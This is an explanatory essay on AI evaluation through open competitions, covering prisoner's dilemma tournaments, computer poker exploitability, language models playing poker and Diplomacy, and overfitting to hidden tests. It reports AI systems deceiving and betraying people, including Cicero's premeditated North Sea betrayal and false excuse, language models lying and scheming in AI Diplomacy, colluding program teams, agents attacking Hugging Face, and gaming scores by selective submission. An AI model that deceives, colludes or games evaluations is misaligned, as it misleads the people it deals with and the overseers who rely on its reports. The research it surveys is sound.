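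People were easier to extort in the laboratory experiments of *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, where they played against computer strategies. When the game was long enough and the subjects knew they were facing a computer, the extortionate strategy earned more than the generous one. A strategy that ranks near the bottom of a tournament can therefore do well against the opponents that matter. A high rank also does not show that a strategy is hard to exploit.

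### Winning by numbers

For the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's book, researchers held a new contest in 2004, with random errors in some of the games. They also invited people to enter more than one program. A team from the University of Southampton entered 112 of the 223 programs, just over half the field. (A news report that Marginal Revolution's *Is tit-for-tat the best strategy in games?* (2004) quotes put the number at 60, but the team's own paper gives four groups of 28.)

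Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007), in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*, explain how their programs worked together. Each program opened with a prearranged sequence of moves so the others could recognise it, with an error-correcting code to protect the signal from random mistakes. When an ordinary member recognised its leader, it cooperated while the leader defected, so the leader got 5 points a move. Ordinary members always defected against outsiders, which held most rivals to 1 point a move or less.

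The team's leader won the 2004 contest, finishing 13% ahead of the best program from outside the team. *Prisoner's Dilemma Competition won by ECS team* (Lewis, 2004) quotes team member Nick Jennings as saying, "Our solution beats the standard tit-for-tat strategy." But after the opening signal and two cooperative moves, the leader played Tit for Tat against outsiders. In the team's simulations with errors, ordinary Tit for Tat came sixth of 18. When Rogers and colleagues added a leader and four helpers to those 18 programs, one of the five won 96% of the time.

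Other entrants also tried to win with teams of colluding programs. In *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Slany and Kienreich say they submitted a team of more than 10,000 programs, but the organisers admitted only one. They also entered a colluding program under an invented name, apparently without the organisers noticing. They estimate that another 100 helpers would have put their leader far ahead of Southampton's.

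The organisers of the 2005 contest limited each institution to 20 programs, but Southampton again won the games with errors. Removing weak programs after each round doesn't reliably stop teams from winning either, because in games with errors, team members gain more from cooperating with each other than they lose by serving the leader. When Rogers and colleagues simulated repeatedly dropping the program with the lowest total score, teams of three or more won every time.

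Organisers can't reliably detect collusion from the programs' moves. In a 2005 league that allowed one program per team, Slany and Kienreich suspected two low-ranking programs of helping the winner. They later decided this was probably a coincidence, since the same two programs had also helped Slany and Kienreich's own entry. They prove that no general procedure can decide whether a set of programs is colluding.

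The contest still produced a useful program, Slany and Kienreich's individual entry OmegaTitForTat. It was among the best programs outside the teams in 2004, and a version of it came third in Knight and colleagues' field of 272.

### Prizes by rank

Even without teams, a prize for first place can change what people enter. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld argues that organisers would ideally pay entrants in proportion to the points they earn. But then people would collect money merely for entering, and an entry fee to prevent this might bring the contest under gambling law. Much of the reward is also prestige, which organisers don't control. Organisers usually reward the top-ranked entries instead.

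Awarding prizes only to the top places encourages entrants to take risks. Suppose one strategy has a 10% chance of scoring 100 and coming first, and otherwise scores 0, while another reliably scores 90 and finishes between 10th and 20th. An entrant who wants a prize should choose the first strategy, even though it averages 10 points and the second averages 90.

Rank prizes also reward spite. Suppose a program could secretly take 100 points from an opponent without losing any itself. It would gain nothing if it were paid by points. Under ranking, it might overtake the opponent, so the damage could be worth giving up a few points of its own. Oesterheld thinks this matters little in the simple prisoner's dilemma, where players have few ways to hurt each other without losing much themselves. It matters more in complex games and in small fields; with only two entrants, whenever one drops in rank,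 the other rises.

To remove the incentive, Oesterheld proposes splitting the entrants into two groups at random. Every program plays only against the other group, and the organiser ranks each group separately, so no program can improve its rank by harming its opponents. With 40 entrants, however, each program meets 20 opponents instead of 39, which makes its score a less reliable guide to its quality. Outsiders might also combine the two rankings, or rerun the programs as a single tournament, and give the prestige to the overall winner. The organiser could publish only the order of finish, but then readers couldn't tell a narrow win from a large one, and entrants would have even more reason to gamble.

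The remedy would not stop a team like Southampton's, because helpers in one group could still feed points to a leader in the other. It would also leave the incentive to take risks, though an evaluator looking for a model's best performance may welcome long shots. Spite is also less of a worry when entrants work separately on fixed tasks, since one entrant's moves then don't affect another's score.

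### Language models as players

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) had language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the iterated prisoner's dilemma against classic strategies such as Tit for Tat, and varied the chance that a match would end after each move. The models were competitive. Google's exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's kept cooperating even when this sharply lowered their scores. Payne and Alloui-Cros chose the models and wrote the instructions themselves, and nobody was competing to get the best possible play out of them, so the results describe how the models behaved in one setup.

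The Open Strategy Dictator Game is an online contest that lets outsiders take part. Each entrant writes a few paragraphs that tell a player how to behave. In every round one player, the dictator, divides a fixed sum between itself and another player, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 makes the decision after reading both players' texts. A player's payoff is the logarithm of its share, which favours fairness. If two players each take one turn as dictator, each gets 2 × ln 0.5 = −1.39 in total when both split the money equally, and ln 0.9 + ln 0.1 = −2.41 when both keep 90%. Since the same model plays every part, a text that manipulates it could beat a good strategy. The organiser reads the entries and rejects clear attempts to do this.

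Some researchers on cooperative AI doubt that another round of such games will reveal much about how agents would behave elsewhere. Real situations are more complicated, and rewording a game without changing its rules or payoffs can change what a model does. Models have probably read about the prisoner's dilemma in training, and they may recognise that they are being tested. A model might also cooperate only because it is too poor a strategist to see what it could gain by defecting, so its cooperation would be no reassurance about a better strategist. This last concern applies more to the models of 2025 than to the agents that worked together to attack Hugging Face in July 2026.

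The same researchers would rather measure one property at a time across many tasks, such as whether an agent keeps its commitments or how easily others can exploit it. They would then use simulated games to check whether those measurements predict what happens when agents interact.

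## The Annual Computer Poker Competition

In Axelrod's tournaments, a program's rank depended on who else had entered, and he had no independent measure of how good the winner was. Two-player poker has such a measure, because researchers can calculate, or at least estimate, how much a program would lose to the best possible opponent. They did this for several entrants in the Annual Computer Poker Competition, which ran from 2006 to 2018, so we can check whether its winners were also hard to beat.

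The programs played Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards appear face up over four rounds of betting. Before seeing any cards, one player must bet a fixed amount called the small blind, and another must bet twice as much, called the big blind. Players can then fold (give up the pot), call (match the other's bet) or raise. In limit poker the rules fix the size of each bet. In no-limit poker players can bet any amount up to all their chips, so the game has far more possible situations.

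### Entrants and scoring

The first competition drew five teams, according to Littman and Zinkevich's *The 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition*. Three came from Carnegie Mellon, Monash and the University of Alberta, which hosted the event. The other two were individuals from California and Denmark. All their programs played two-player limit hold'em. By 2012 the competition also had two-player no-limit and three-player limit games, as a member of Alberta's team explained in IEEE Spectrum's *Champions Declared in AI Poker Tournament*.

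To reduce the effect of luck, the organisers used duplicate matches. Two programs played 1,000 hands, and the organisers then reset them and dealt the same cards again with the seats swapped. Suppose program A wins 10 big blinds with a pair of aces in the first match, and B wins 6 with the same aces in the second. Each program has had the good cards once, so A's lead of 4 is a fairer sign of skill than either result alone. Some luck remains, and in the main 2006 tournament each pair of programs played 40,000 hands.

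Later competitions named two champion programs in each game. One had the highest total winnings against the whole field. The other won an "instant run-off", in which the organisers repeatedly removed the program with the worst results and recalculated the scores of the rest.

The two methods can produce different winners. Suppose program A wins 600 chips from a weak program, C, but loses 20 to program B, while B wins only 100 from C. A averages (600 − 20)/2 = 290 chips and B averages (100 + 20)/2 = 60, so A wins on total winnings. In the run-off, C is eliminated first, and B then beats A.

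Something similar happened in limit hold'em in 2010. PULPO, by Marv Andersen, was the champion on total winnings, and Rockhopper, by David Lin, was the run-off champion (University of Alberta Computer Poker Research Group, 2010). PULPO lost narrowly to Rockhopper but did better against the field as a whole.

Sometimes no ranking fits all the results. In 2006 BluffBot beat Monash's program, which beat Teddy, which beat BluffBot.

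The margins between the top programs could also be too small to rank them reliably. The organiser's announcement *2017 No-limit Hold'em results available* reported just over 65% confidence that the first two programs on total winnings were in the right order, and said that settling the matter would cost too much. In February 2016, Spice (2016), in *CMU Pokerbot Extends Hot Streak at Computer Poker Contest*, reported that Carnegie Mellon's Baby Tartanian8 had come first in no-limit on total winnings and third in the run-off. Six months later Waugh (2016), in *ACPC 2016*, admitted that the extra matches meant to separate the top four programs had all used the same sequence of cards, a mistake that someone outside the organising team had noticed. Spice and Froelich, in *Carnegie Mellon “Baby Tartanian8” Pokerbot Sweeps Annual Competition*, reported that after the correction Baby Tartanian8 had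 won both titles.

### Exploitability

Poker researchers measure exploitability, the average loss to the best possible opponent, in thousandths of a big blind per hand. Since the two players swap seats after every hand, they average the losses from both seats:

exploitability = (loss as small blind + loss as big blind) / 2.

A program that always folds loses its small blind (500 thousandths of a big blind) on half the hands and its big blind (1,000 thousandths) on the other half. Its exploitability, the most an opponent can win from it, is therefore the average of the two, 750 thousandths per hand. A rule of thumb among professionals is that a strong player should aim to win at least 50 thousandths per hand.

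In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a strategy with zero exploitability is called a Nash equilibrium strategy. It at least breaks even on average against any opponent, but it may win less from weak opponents than a riskier strategy would. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the equilibrium strategy is to choose each option a third of the time. Suppose each game is played for one big blind, and another player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always chooses paper wins half the games against this player and loses a quarter, so the player's exploitability is 250 thousandths of a big blind per game. But if both players enter a tournament where everyone else always chooses scissors, the more exploitable player wins it, gaining an average of 250 per game from each of those opponents while the equilibrium player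 only breaks even.

### How exploitable the entrants were

Two-player limit hold'em has about 9 × 10¹⁷ possible states, and a computer examining three billion a second would need ten years to go through them all. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, found a faster way to calculate the best response to a program. They grouped together all states that look the same to an onlooker who can't see the private cards, which let them reuse most of the work. They also treated hands that differ only in suit as the same where the suit made no difference. With 72 processors, the calculation took just over a day. Several entrants in the 2010 competition gave them access to their programs:

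| Program | Result against Rockhopper | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean, run-off version | −3 | 135 |
| Hyperborean, total-winnings version | −1 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 | 237 |
| Rockhopper (run-off champion) | | 300 |
| GS6 | −37 | 318 |
| PULPO (total-winnings champion) | −9 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 | 422 |
| Always fold | | 750 |

The two champions ranked fourth and sixth of the seven in exploitability. Alberta's Hyperborean roughly tied with Rockhopper in direct play but was less than half as exploitable. PULPO's author knowingly accepted more risk to win more from weak opponents.

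These figures describe a worst case. Johanson and colleagues point out that an opponent who doesn't know a program's whole strategy in advance is unlikely to win that much from it. The calculation also let researchers track progress, and Alberta's own programs had become steadily less exploitable over four years.

No-limit hold'em, with more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, was still far too large for an exact calculation. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) therefore introduced a test called local best response. The test is a simple poker program whose one great advantage is that it can look up how often its opponent would take each action with each possible hand.

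The test uses this to estimate which hand the program probably holds. Suppose a strong hand and a weak one are equally likely, and the program raises with 90% of strong hands and 30% of weak ones. After a raise, the chance that its hand is strong is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. The test does this calculation for all 1,326 possible hands. It then chooses the most profitable action, assuming that the program may fold immediately but that otherwise nobody will bet again. A perfect opponent would plan further ahead and could win more. The test's winnings are therefore a lower bound on the program's exploitability, apart from sampling error.

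Lisý and Bowling ran the test with 56 bet sizes in two ways. In one the test could bet from the first round. In the other it only checked or called until the third round, when more of the shared cards were visible. It won these amounts, in thousandths of a big blind per hand:

| Program | Betting from the first round | Waiting until the third round |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 619 | 5,062 |
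| Hyperborean 2014 | 574 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 763 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 2,429 | 3,302 |

Every program would lose at least four times as much to its worst opponent as it would by folding every hand. Slumbot and Act1 had come second and third in the 2016 run-off, where less than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand separated the top three programs in each match. Both had a weakness more than a hundred times larger than that margin. Slumbot had beaten Act1 but lost more in the test.

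Beating the other entrants therefore did not show that a program was strong against the best possible opponent. Most of the weakness came from a shortcut that the leading programs shared, which was to treat similar hands as identical so that the game became small enough to solve. Their rivals played on the same principle and were mostly trying to approximate an equilibrium, so they were poorly placed to exploit this weakness. They also lacked access to each program's full strategy, which the test used and which the developers of Slumbot and Act1 had agreed to provide.

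The table also shows an elicitation gap in the test itself. If Lisý and Bowling had tried only the first way of betting, they might have concluded that both versions of Hyperborean were safer than always folding. A poor result from the test is also weak evidence that a program is safe. The test lost 536 per hand to a program that distinguished every hand but considered only a few bet sizes, although a full best response using the same bet sizes would have won 90. When the test could use other bet sizes, it won 2,403.

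### Matches against professionals

Programs first beat professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em in specially arranged matches. Carnegie Mellon's Libratus played four professionals over 20 days in January 2017. According to Fortune (2017), it finished more than $1.7 million in chips ahead after 120,000 hands. That is over 0.14 big blinds per hand. Tuomas Sandholm, who built Libratus with Noam Brown, had put its chance of winning at 50%.

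DeepStack, developed by the University of Alberta and two Czech universities, also beat professionals, over about 44,000 hands in a study published in 2017. Both systems recalculated their strategy during a hand, whereas earlier programs had looked up an answer to a simplified game. DeepStack's team, which included Lisý and Bowling, tested it with local best response, which lost heavily. That result is better evidence than a contest win, though local best response had also lost to a program that later turned out to have a serious weakness.

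A long match gives professionals time to study a program and adapt to it, which most competition entrants did not do. But a few professionals are still only a sample of possible opponents. Such matches are also expensive. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) notes that organisers must offer top players what they could earn elsewhere and that a match may need to run for weeks to reduce the effect of luck, which puts it beyond small research groups.

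In 2019 Brown and Sandholm's Pluribus beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em. With more than two players, there is often no strategy that guarantees at least breaking even, or it is too hard to calculate one (Fortune, 2019). Researchers therefore can't use exploitability as a simple measure of Pluribus's strength, and the evidence for that strength comes mainly from its results against people.

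### Where the advances came from

Open entry brought in good programs from outside the universities. Individuals wrote PULPO, Rockhopper and Slumbot, and Eric Jackson's Slumbot won the last competition in 2018. But among the 2010 limit programs whose exploitability was measured, the least exploitable came from Alberta's laboratory.

Johanson and colleagues credit the competitors with finding faster ways to solve games and better ways to simplify them. The most influential method was counterfactual regret minimisation, which Alberta's researchers published in 2008. A program plays against itself many times and tracks how much better each alternative action would have done. This difference is called regret. The program then chooses actions with higher regret more often, and its average strategy approaches an equilibrium. By 2016 the most successful no-limit entrants all used some version of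 the method. The competition gave people outside Alberta a reason to adopt and improve it.

The largest advances happened outside the contest. In 2015 Alberta's Cepheus essentially solved two-player limit hold'em, using over 900 processor-years of computation and 11 terabytes of storage. Libratus used more than 15 million processor-hours. The competition's rules did not allow entries on this scale. Baby Tartanian8's creators had to simplify its strategy to fit a limit on disk space. Lisý and Bowling expected this to have made the program highly exploitable, but they did not test it. According to Provost and colleagues, by the time the competition ended, its limits on computing no longer suited programs that reason during play.

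The contest's contribution to these systems is hard to judge. Alberta and Carnegie Mellon had both competed since 2006, so their researchers had years of practice and many rivals to learn from. But laboratory tests exposed the entrants' weaknesses, which the contest scores alone would not have revealed.

### Language models at the table

Poker contests returned in 2025 with language models as the players. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* reports that OpenAI's o3 won a five-day tournament of nine models, although most of them struggled with bluffing and basic arithmetic. Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, another no-limit hold'em test of language models, reports that no model dominated.

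The most prominent series is Game Arena, which Google DeepMind and the competition platform Kaggle launched in August 2025 with chess. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced a tournament of two-player no-limit poker among the top eight models on the poker leaderboard. Kelly says poker tests how models handle uncertainty and adapt to an opponent's style. Game Arena also added Werewolf, a game of hidden roles in which researchers can observe a model's ability to deceive without real-world stakes.

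Game Arena puts every model in a standard harness, which makes the comparison fairer, but nobody competes to build the harness that gets the most out of any one model. The result shows which model plays best in the organisers' setup, against the other models they selected. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* acknowledged at the launch that specialised game programs would beat every frontier model.

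Provost and colleagues used a stronger and more stable opponent, a program called GTO Wizard AI that plays close to equilibrium. In 2022 it had beaten Slumbot by 194 thousandths of a big blind per hand. They had each language model play 5,000 hands against it, with a statistical correction for luck:

| Player | Loss per hand |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | 160 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | 178 |
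| GPT-5.3, high reasoning | 182 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 204 |
| Always fold | 646 |
| GPT-4 | 1,362 |

Always folding lost less than 750 here, presumably because GTO Wizard AI sometimes folded first. The best models played far better than GPT-4, but GPT-5.3 still misread its own cards in about 2% of hands. GPT-5.3's higher reasoning setting cost almost four times as much and made no clear difference, whereas larger token budgets did make a difference in AISI's hacking tests.

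These losses don't measure exploitability. Someone who always chooses rock breaks even against an equilibrium player at rock-paper-scissors, but loses every game to an opponent who notices. GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents, so it doesn't exploit that kind of predictability. Provost and colleagues think the models are probably highly exploitable. For example, GPT-5.3 reraised a first raise only with its very best hands, so an observant opponent could infer what it held.

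The models also had no tools or worked examples, so they might have scored far higher with better elicitation. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players* reports that language models lost to traditional poker algorithms when unaided but did far better when they could call a solver, a program that calculates near-equilibrium play. The score with the solver would be the relevant one for a dangerous-capability evaluation.

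*Sequoia, OpenAI, and Citadel Host Pokerbot Tournament at Harvard* (Sreedhar, 2026) describes a November 2026 contest that let entrants choose their own methods. Students had 60 minutes to build a bot for a poker variant they had never seen, using AI tools to write much of the code. The bots then played 10,000 games against each other, and the national grand prize was $100,000. One competitor said that people could do pretty well without knowing how to play poker. This format shows more of what a person and a model can build together, though a bot's ranking still depends on the other bots.

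Organisers can add an absolute measure of performance if the game is small enough. Softmax runs a contest where AI players compete at four versions of poker, two of them simple enough to solve exactly. For those two, it calculates each player's exploitability and publishes it alongside the contest results.

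## Diplomacy contests and leagues

Players in the board game Diplomacy, unlike those in two-player poker, have a reason to cooperate, and one who never does will probably lose. Seven players each control a European power before the First World War and compete for 34 territories called supply centres. Anyone who gains 18 wins outright. Each turn, the players negotiate in private, then write their orders secretly and reveal them all at once. An army or fleet can support another unit's attack, including another player's. All units are equally strong, so an army that attacks another without support fails, but with a neighbour's support it attacks with a strength of 2 against 1 and wins. Agreements aren't binding, so a neighbour who promised support may attack instead.

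Evaluators are interested in Diplomacy because success seems to require the ability to persuade, form alliances and sometimes deceive, and these abilities could do serious harm outside a game. The written orders also let researchers compare what players did with what they had promised.

### The negotiation league

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition is a yearly contest for programs that bargain with each other. In 2017 and 2018 it included Diplomacy, for which entrants submitted negotiation algorithms. *The Challenge of Negotiation in the Game of Diplomacy* (de Jonge et al., 2018) reports that no entry in either year did significantly better than a program that didn't negotiate. Ranking the entrants only against each other would not have shown this, because a ranking has a winner even when no entry beats that baseline.

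However, programs can gain from negotiating. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár and colleagues (2022) took agents that had learned from human games and then improved through practice. When these agents could agree on binding contracts about their next moves, they outperformed agents that couldn't negotiate. The league had therefore failed to bring out an ability that better programs could have had.

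The likely reason is the methods available at the time. Diplomacy programs mostly followed hand-written rules and exchanged proposals in a fixed format. To benefit from a deal, a program must judge its value, which depends on what several other players will do. Programs became much better at choosing moves in 2019, when researchers trained a neural network on about 150,000 human games. Open entry helps little if no team has the necessary data and techniques.

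### Cicero's results

Meta's Cicero came from one well-equipped laboratory. Its 26 creators included Noam Brown, who had co-created the poker program Libratus, and they had records of 125,261 online games, about a third of them with the players' messages. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe how Cicero negotiates:

1. It predicts every player's moves from the board and the conversations so far, assuming that people play partly out of habit and partly for advantage.
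2. It works out its own best moves in response.
3. It selects moves for itself and for the player it is writing to, and a language model writes a message to fit them.
4. Filters remove messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or would harm Cicero's position, for example by revealing an attack.

Cicero replans whenever it sends or receives a message, and it plays its latest plan when time runs out.

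Between August and October 2022, Meta entered Cicero anonymously in 40 games of an online league, against 82 people. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and games ended after eight game years. If nobody had won outright, each player's score was proportional to the square of their supply centre count. For example, if the players finished with 12, 8, 6, 4, 4, 0 and 0 centres, the squares would add up to 276, so the leader would score 144/276, or 52%, with only 35% of the centres.

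Cicero's average score was 25.8%, while its opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second of the 19 who had played at least five. The ranking among those 19 is more reliable, since luck matters a great deal over two or three games. Cicero also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

The format suited a computer. In *On the Diplomacy AI*, the writer and Diplomacy player Zvi Mowshowitz argues that five minutes is very little time for a person to negotiate with six others but plenty for a program. Cicero also rarely punished players who betrayed it, which opponents could have exploited if they had known which player was the computer and had met it often enough to learn its habits. Mowshowitz did not expect Cicero to do well at the world championship, where turns are longer.

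The supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* explains that Meta did not tell players about the program beforehand because, in earlier experiments without messages, some people had tried to identify it so that they could attack it. Meta told the players after the experiment and then asked their permission to publish the conversations. An evaluator who wants human opponents to play naturally must also choose between informing them and getting undisturbed results.

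### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that Cicero had reached human level while being "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to. Their method made its messages match its current plan, but it did little to make Cicero keep its word. Cicero chose the move *a* with the highest value of

u(*a*) + λ × ln τ(*a*),

where u is the expected value of the move, τ is the probability that a human would make it after the same conversations, and λ is 0.003. Suppose Cicero has promised to stay out of a region, and that a human who had said the same would stay out 90% of the time and attack 1% of the time. The promise then adds only 0.003 × ln(0.90/0.01) = 0.0135 in favour of staying out. If u is a share of the final score, Cicero will attack whenever it expects to gain more than 1.35 percentage points. Promises about later turns were weaker still, because the planner chose moves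 only for the current turn and a model that imitated people filled in the rest.

Cicero could thus betray an ally without having planned to. But in *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) argue from game transcripts that some of its deception was premeditated. In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised England to defend it. Once England believed the promise, Cicero told Germany so. Park and colleagues point out that a change of mind can't explain this, since the plan with Germany came first. In another game Cicero went offline for ten minutes and later said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. That message was false, though it looks more like imitation of human small talk than strategy.

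These examples show that Cicero deceived people but not how often. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) measured how often it did so in 24 new games. They told the players that a computer was taking part, recorded each player's plans before negotiation, and used software to extract promises and suggestions from the messages.

| | Cicero to humans | Humans to humans |
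|---|---|---|
| Messages that broke a commitment | 0.76% | 1.5% |
| Messages that the recipient thought were lies | 14.4% | 7.1% |
| Persuasion attempts that succeeded | 10.9% | 21.1% |

Cicero apparently broke its word less often than people did, though people suspected it more. The first row is only a rough estimate. About half of the messages that the software flagged were false alarms, and the software looked for promises about particular moves, so it could miss the betrayal of a general alliance. Cicero could also have a low overall rate and still commit a few serious deceptions like the one in the North Sea.

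The persuasion result is more surprising, because Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Copies of Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if all players were equally good. Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games in which all seven players were copies of Cicero and only three could send messages. Playing France rather than Russia added 2.8 supply centres, while the most useful kind of communication added about 0.2, which could have been chance. They conclude that Cicero won more through strategy than through communication.

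Outsiders found that Cicero was not better than most people at persuading others, though an evaluator who saw only the league results could easily have concluded that it was. They also found deception that Meta's paper had not reported. They could do this because Meta had released Cicero's code and given researchers access to game data.

### AI Diplomacy

Cicero could only play Diplomacy. *AI Diplomacy* describes a version of the game for general-purpose language models, which the technology publication Every launched in June 2025. Eighteen models took part, seven to a game, and each could send up to five messages per negotiation. The publication reported that the most successful models lied and betrayed their allies, that OpenAI's o3 schemed, and that Anthropic's Claude models often chose peace over winning. These are impressions from watching games, and they may depend on the models and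 instructions Every chose.

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, describe the harness and a more controlled test. The harness turns the board into text that lists each unit's legal moves, nearby enemies and the shortest routes to unclaimed centres. It also gives the model a private diary and a record of its relations with the other powers. In the test, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small model from Mistral. The score was the number of years survived, up to 25, plus the number of supply centres held, with a bonus for winning early. A model that reached the end with 16 centres would score 41.

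o3 came first with 41.2, but its margin of error overlapped with those of the next five models. Gemma 3, a small Google model, came last with 29.4. Testing a model cost between $15 and $250. Duffy and colleagues deliberately used simple instructions to see how the models played by default, so the scores don't show the best that any of them could do.

Changing the instructions made a large difference. The smaller models often ordered their units to hold, or stay put, which usually wastes a turn. Duffy and colleagues wrote three increasingly aggressive sets of instructions, and the last included the line "HOLDS = 0% WIN RATE." The share of hold orders from another Mistral model, Mistral-Small, fell from 58.9% to 24.1%. Devstral-Small went from winning 3 games out of 10 to winning 9. Ten games is a small sample, but if the instructions had made no difference, a gap that large would arise only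 about 2% of the time.

The researchers tested changes by replaying a single turn many times, which used about one eightieth of the text that full games would have needed. Models made fewer failed moves when the harness repeated the list of legal moves and included worked examples. They also did better when the harness left out the record of earlier orders, which they had tended to copy.

o3, one of the strongest models, beat Kimi K2 by 3.1 points when the models could not negotiate by message. When they could, its lead was only 0.65 points, too little to distinguish from chance. o3 stayed on good terms with its neighbours even when it was winning, and Duffy and colleagues suggest that this made it less likely to take their territory. If so, a model's skill at building good relations could lower its score.

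Duffy and colleagues therefore also measured persuasion directly. In a replayed turn, every other player regarded Turkey as an enemy, and the model playing Turkey had to win them over. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 did best. Lies and apologies worked better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. However, the other players were all copies of Mistral-Small, and other models may respond differently.

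The researchers also used GPT-4o to judge whether four models kept their promises, in eight games per model. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the smallest share, 35%, and Kimi K2 the largest, 51%. The models broke promises to support another player's unit more often, 66% to 76% of the time. Incompetence may explain part of this, because the judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise and the models often wrote invalid support orders. An evaluator who treated every broken promise as deceit would overestimate how deceptive the weaker models were.

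Outsiders can try to improve a model's play because Every published the code. But in the published tests, the researchers wrote the instructions, and no outside teams competed to get the best play from each model.

### Should anyone reward skill at manipulation?

Some people concerned about AI safety objected to Cicero on principle. They compared it to gain-of-function research, in which biologists give a pathogen new abilities to study it and may make it more dangerous. A program that wins at Diplomacy by talking must influence people who have reason to distrust it, and critics saw few beneficial uses for that ability. Mowshowitz agreed with another commentator that the main news was Meta's decision to build such a program, and he thought worse of the company for it.

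A commenter on Mowshowitz's article argued that Cicero's deception was too narrow to matter outside the game, and compared it to a computer opponent in a strategy game breaking a peace treaty at random. The commenter thought the objection to Cicero made sense only to someone who expected human-level AI within about five years. Others noted that Cicero had won while mostly cooperating. Some leading Diplomacy players say they seldom lie, because nobody wants an ally with a reputation for treachery.

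By 2025 general-purpose models could negotiate, make alliances and break them without special training, which undermines the claim that the skill is narrow. It also weakens the objection to testing such models, because a test with new instructions measures an ability the model already has, whereas building Cicero created one. The objection still applies if entrants can train their models, and a prize for winning would then pay them to build better manipulators.

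Even a contest limited to instructions could have this effect later. According to Every's article, if a model does well only 10% of the time, developers can train the next model on those successes until it does well 90% of the time. Every presents this as a reason to choose good tests, but the same method would work equally well with records of successful lies.

Much of this research is also useful for defence. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses part of Cicero to detect proposals that are likely to be deceptive. Kramár and colleagues found that agents who break contracts have an advantage over agents who keep them, but a much smaller one when the others punish them for it. The supplement to Meta's paper acknowledges that a program like Cicero could help teach someone a skill or defraud them, and calls for more research on preventing misuse before anyone deploys the technology.

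The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities* makes a similar point about cooperative abilities in general, many of which have both good and bad uses. The foundation particularly wants to fund measurements that distinguish good uses from bad ones. Diplomacy's scoring doesn't do this, because a supply centre counts the same whether a player gained it through a fair deal or by deceiving an ally.

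## Contests with hidden tests, and the evidence on overfitting

An entrant can sometimes raise its contest score without getting better at what the organisers want to measure. An entrant overfits when it does well on a contest's own tests or opponents without being equally good elsewhere. Organisers try to prevent this by hiding some tests until the end, but an entrant can still exploit whatever the hidden tests share with the visible ones.

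### How scores rise without better systems

The simplest way to overfit to a hidden test is to submit many times and keep whatever raises the score. On Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, entrants typically submit predictions for a test set whose answers they can't see, and each score reveals a little about those answers. *The Ladder* (2015) explains that Kaggle therefore uses one part of the test set for the public leaderboard and another for the final ranking. Kaggle also limits how often people can submit.

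A Kaggle contest on particle-physics data about the Higgs boson drew nearly 2,000 participants. The team at the top of the public leaderboard came eighth in the final ranking. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to improve its public score.

Entrants can also tune their systems to known opponents. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) warns that agents can overfit to each other's behaviour, so they seem to improve but would probably fail in the real world.

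A third method is to make many private attempts and publish only the best. Suppose a contest has 100 tasks, and two firms have equally good systems that solve each task with probability 1/2. Scores then vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 1/2 × 1/2) = 5 tasks. The first firm enters once and scores 50 on average. The second tests 20 identical copies and publishes the highest score, which is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean:

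50 + 1.87 × 5 ≈ 59.

Ignoring ties, the second firm wins 95% of the time, because the first wins only if its single score is the highest of 21. On 100 new tasks, the winning copy would average 50 again. With 10,000 tasks instead of 100, the second firm's advantage would shrink from 9 percentage points to about 1.

### The Melting Pot contest

The Melting Pot contest of 2023 tested whether AI agents could cooperate with strangers. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the contest attracted over 600 participants, although only 73 teams submitted agents in the first phase and 23 in the last. The agents played four games in a simple two-dimensional world. In Clean Up, for example, players earn points by eating apples, but apples grow only if somebody cleans the river.

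Entrants could practise the games as much as they liked, but they didn't know which other players their agents would meet in the final test. These players were the organisers' own bots. Some cooperated, some retaliated and some took advantage of others. In some scenarios an entrant's agents were the majority and had to cope with a few bots, while in others they were the minority and had to adapt to how the bots behaved.

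| Phase | Scenarios | What entrants could do |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | Study the bots' code and submit twice a day |
| Practice | 12 hidden | See their scores and adjust their agents for 10 days |
| Final | 51 hidden, including those 12 | Choose up to three earlier submissions, of which the best counted |

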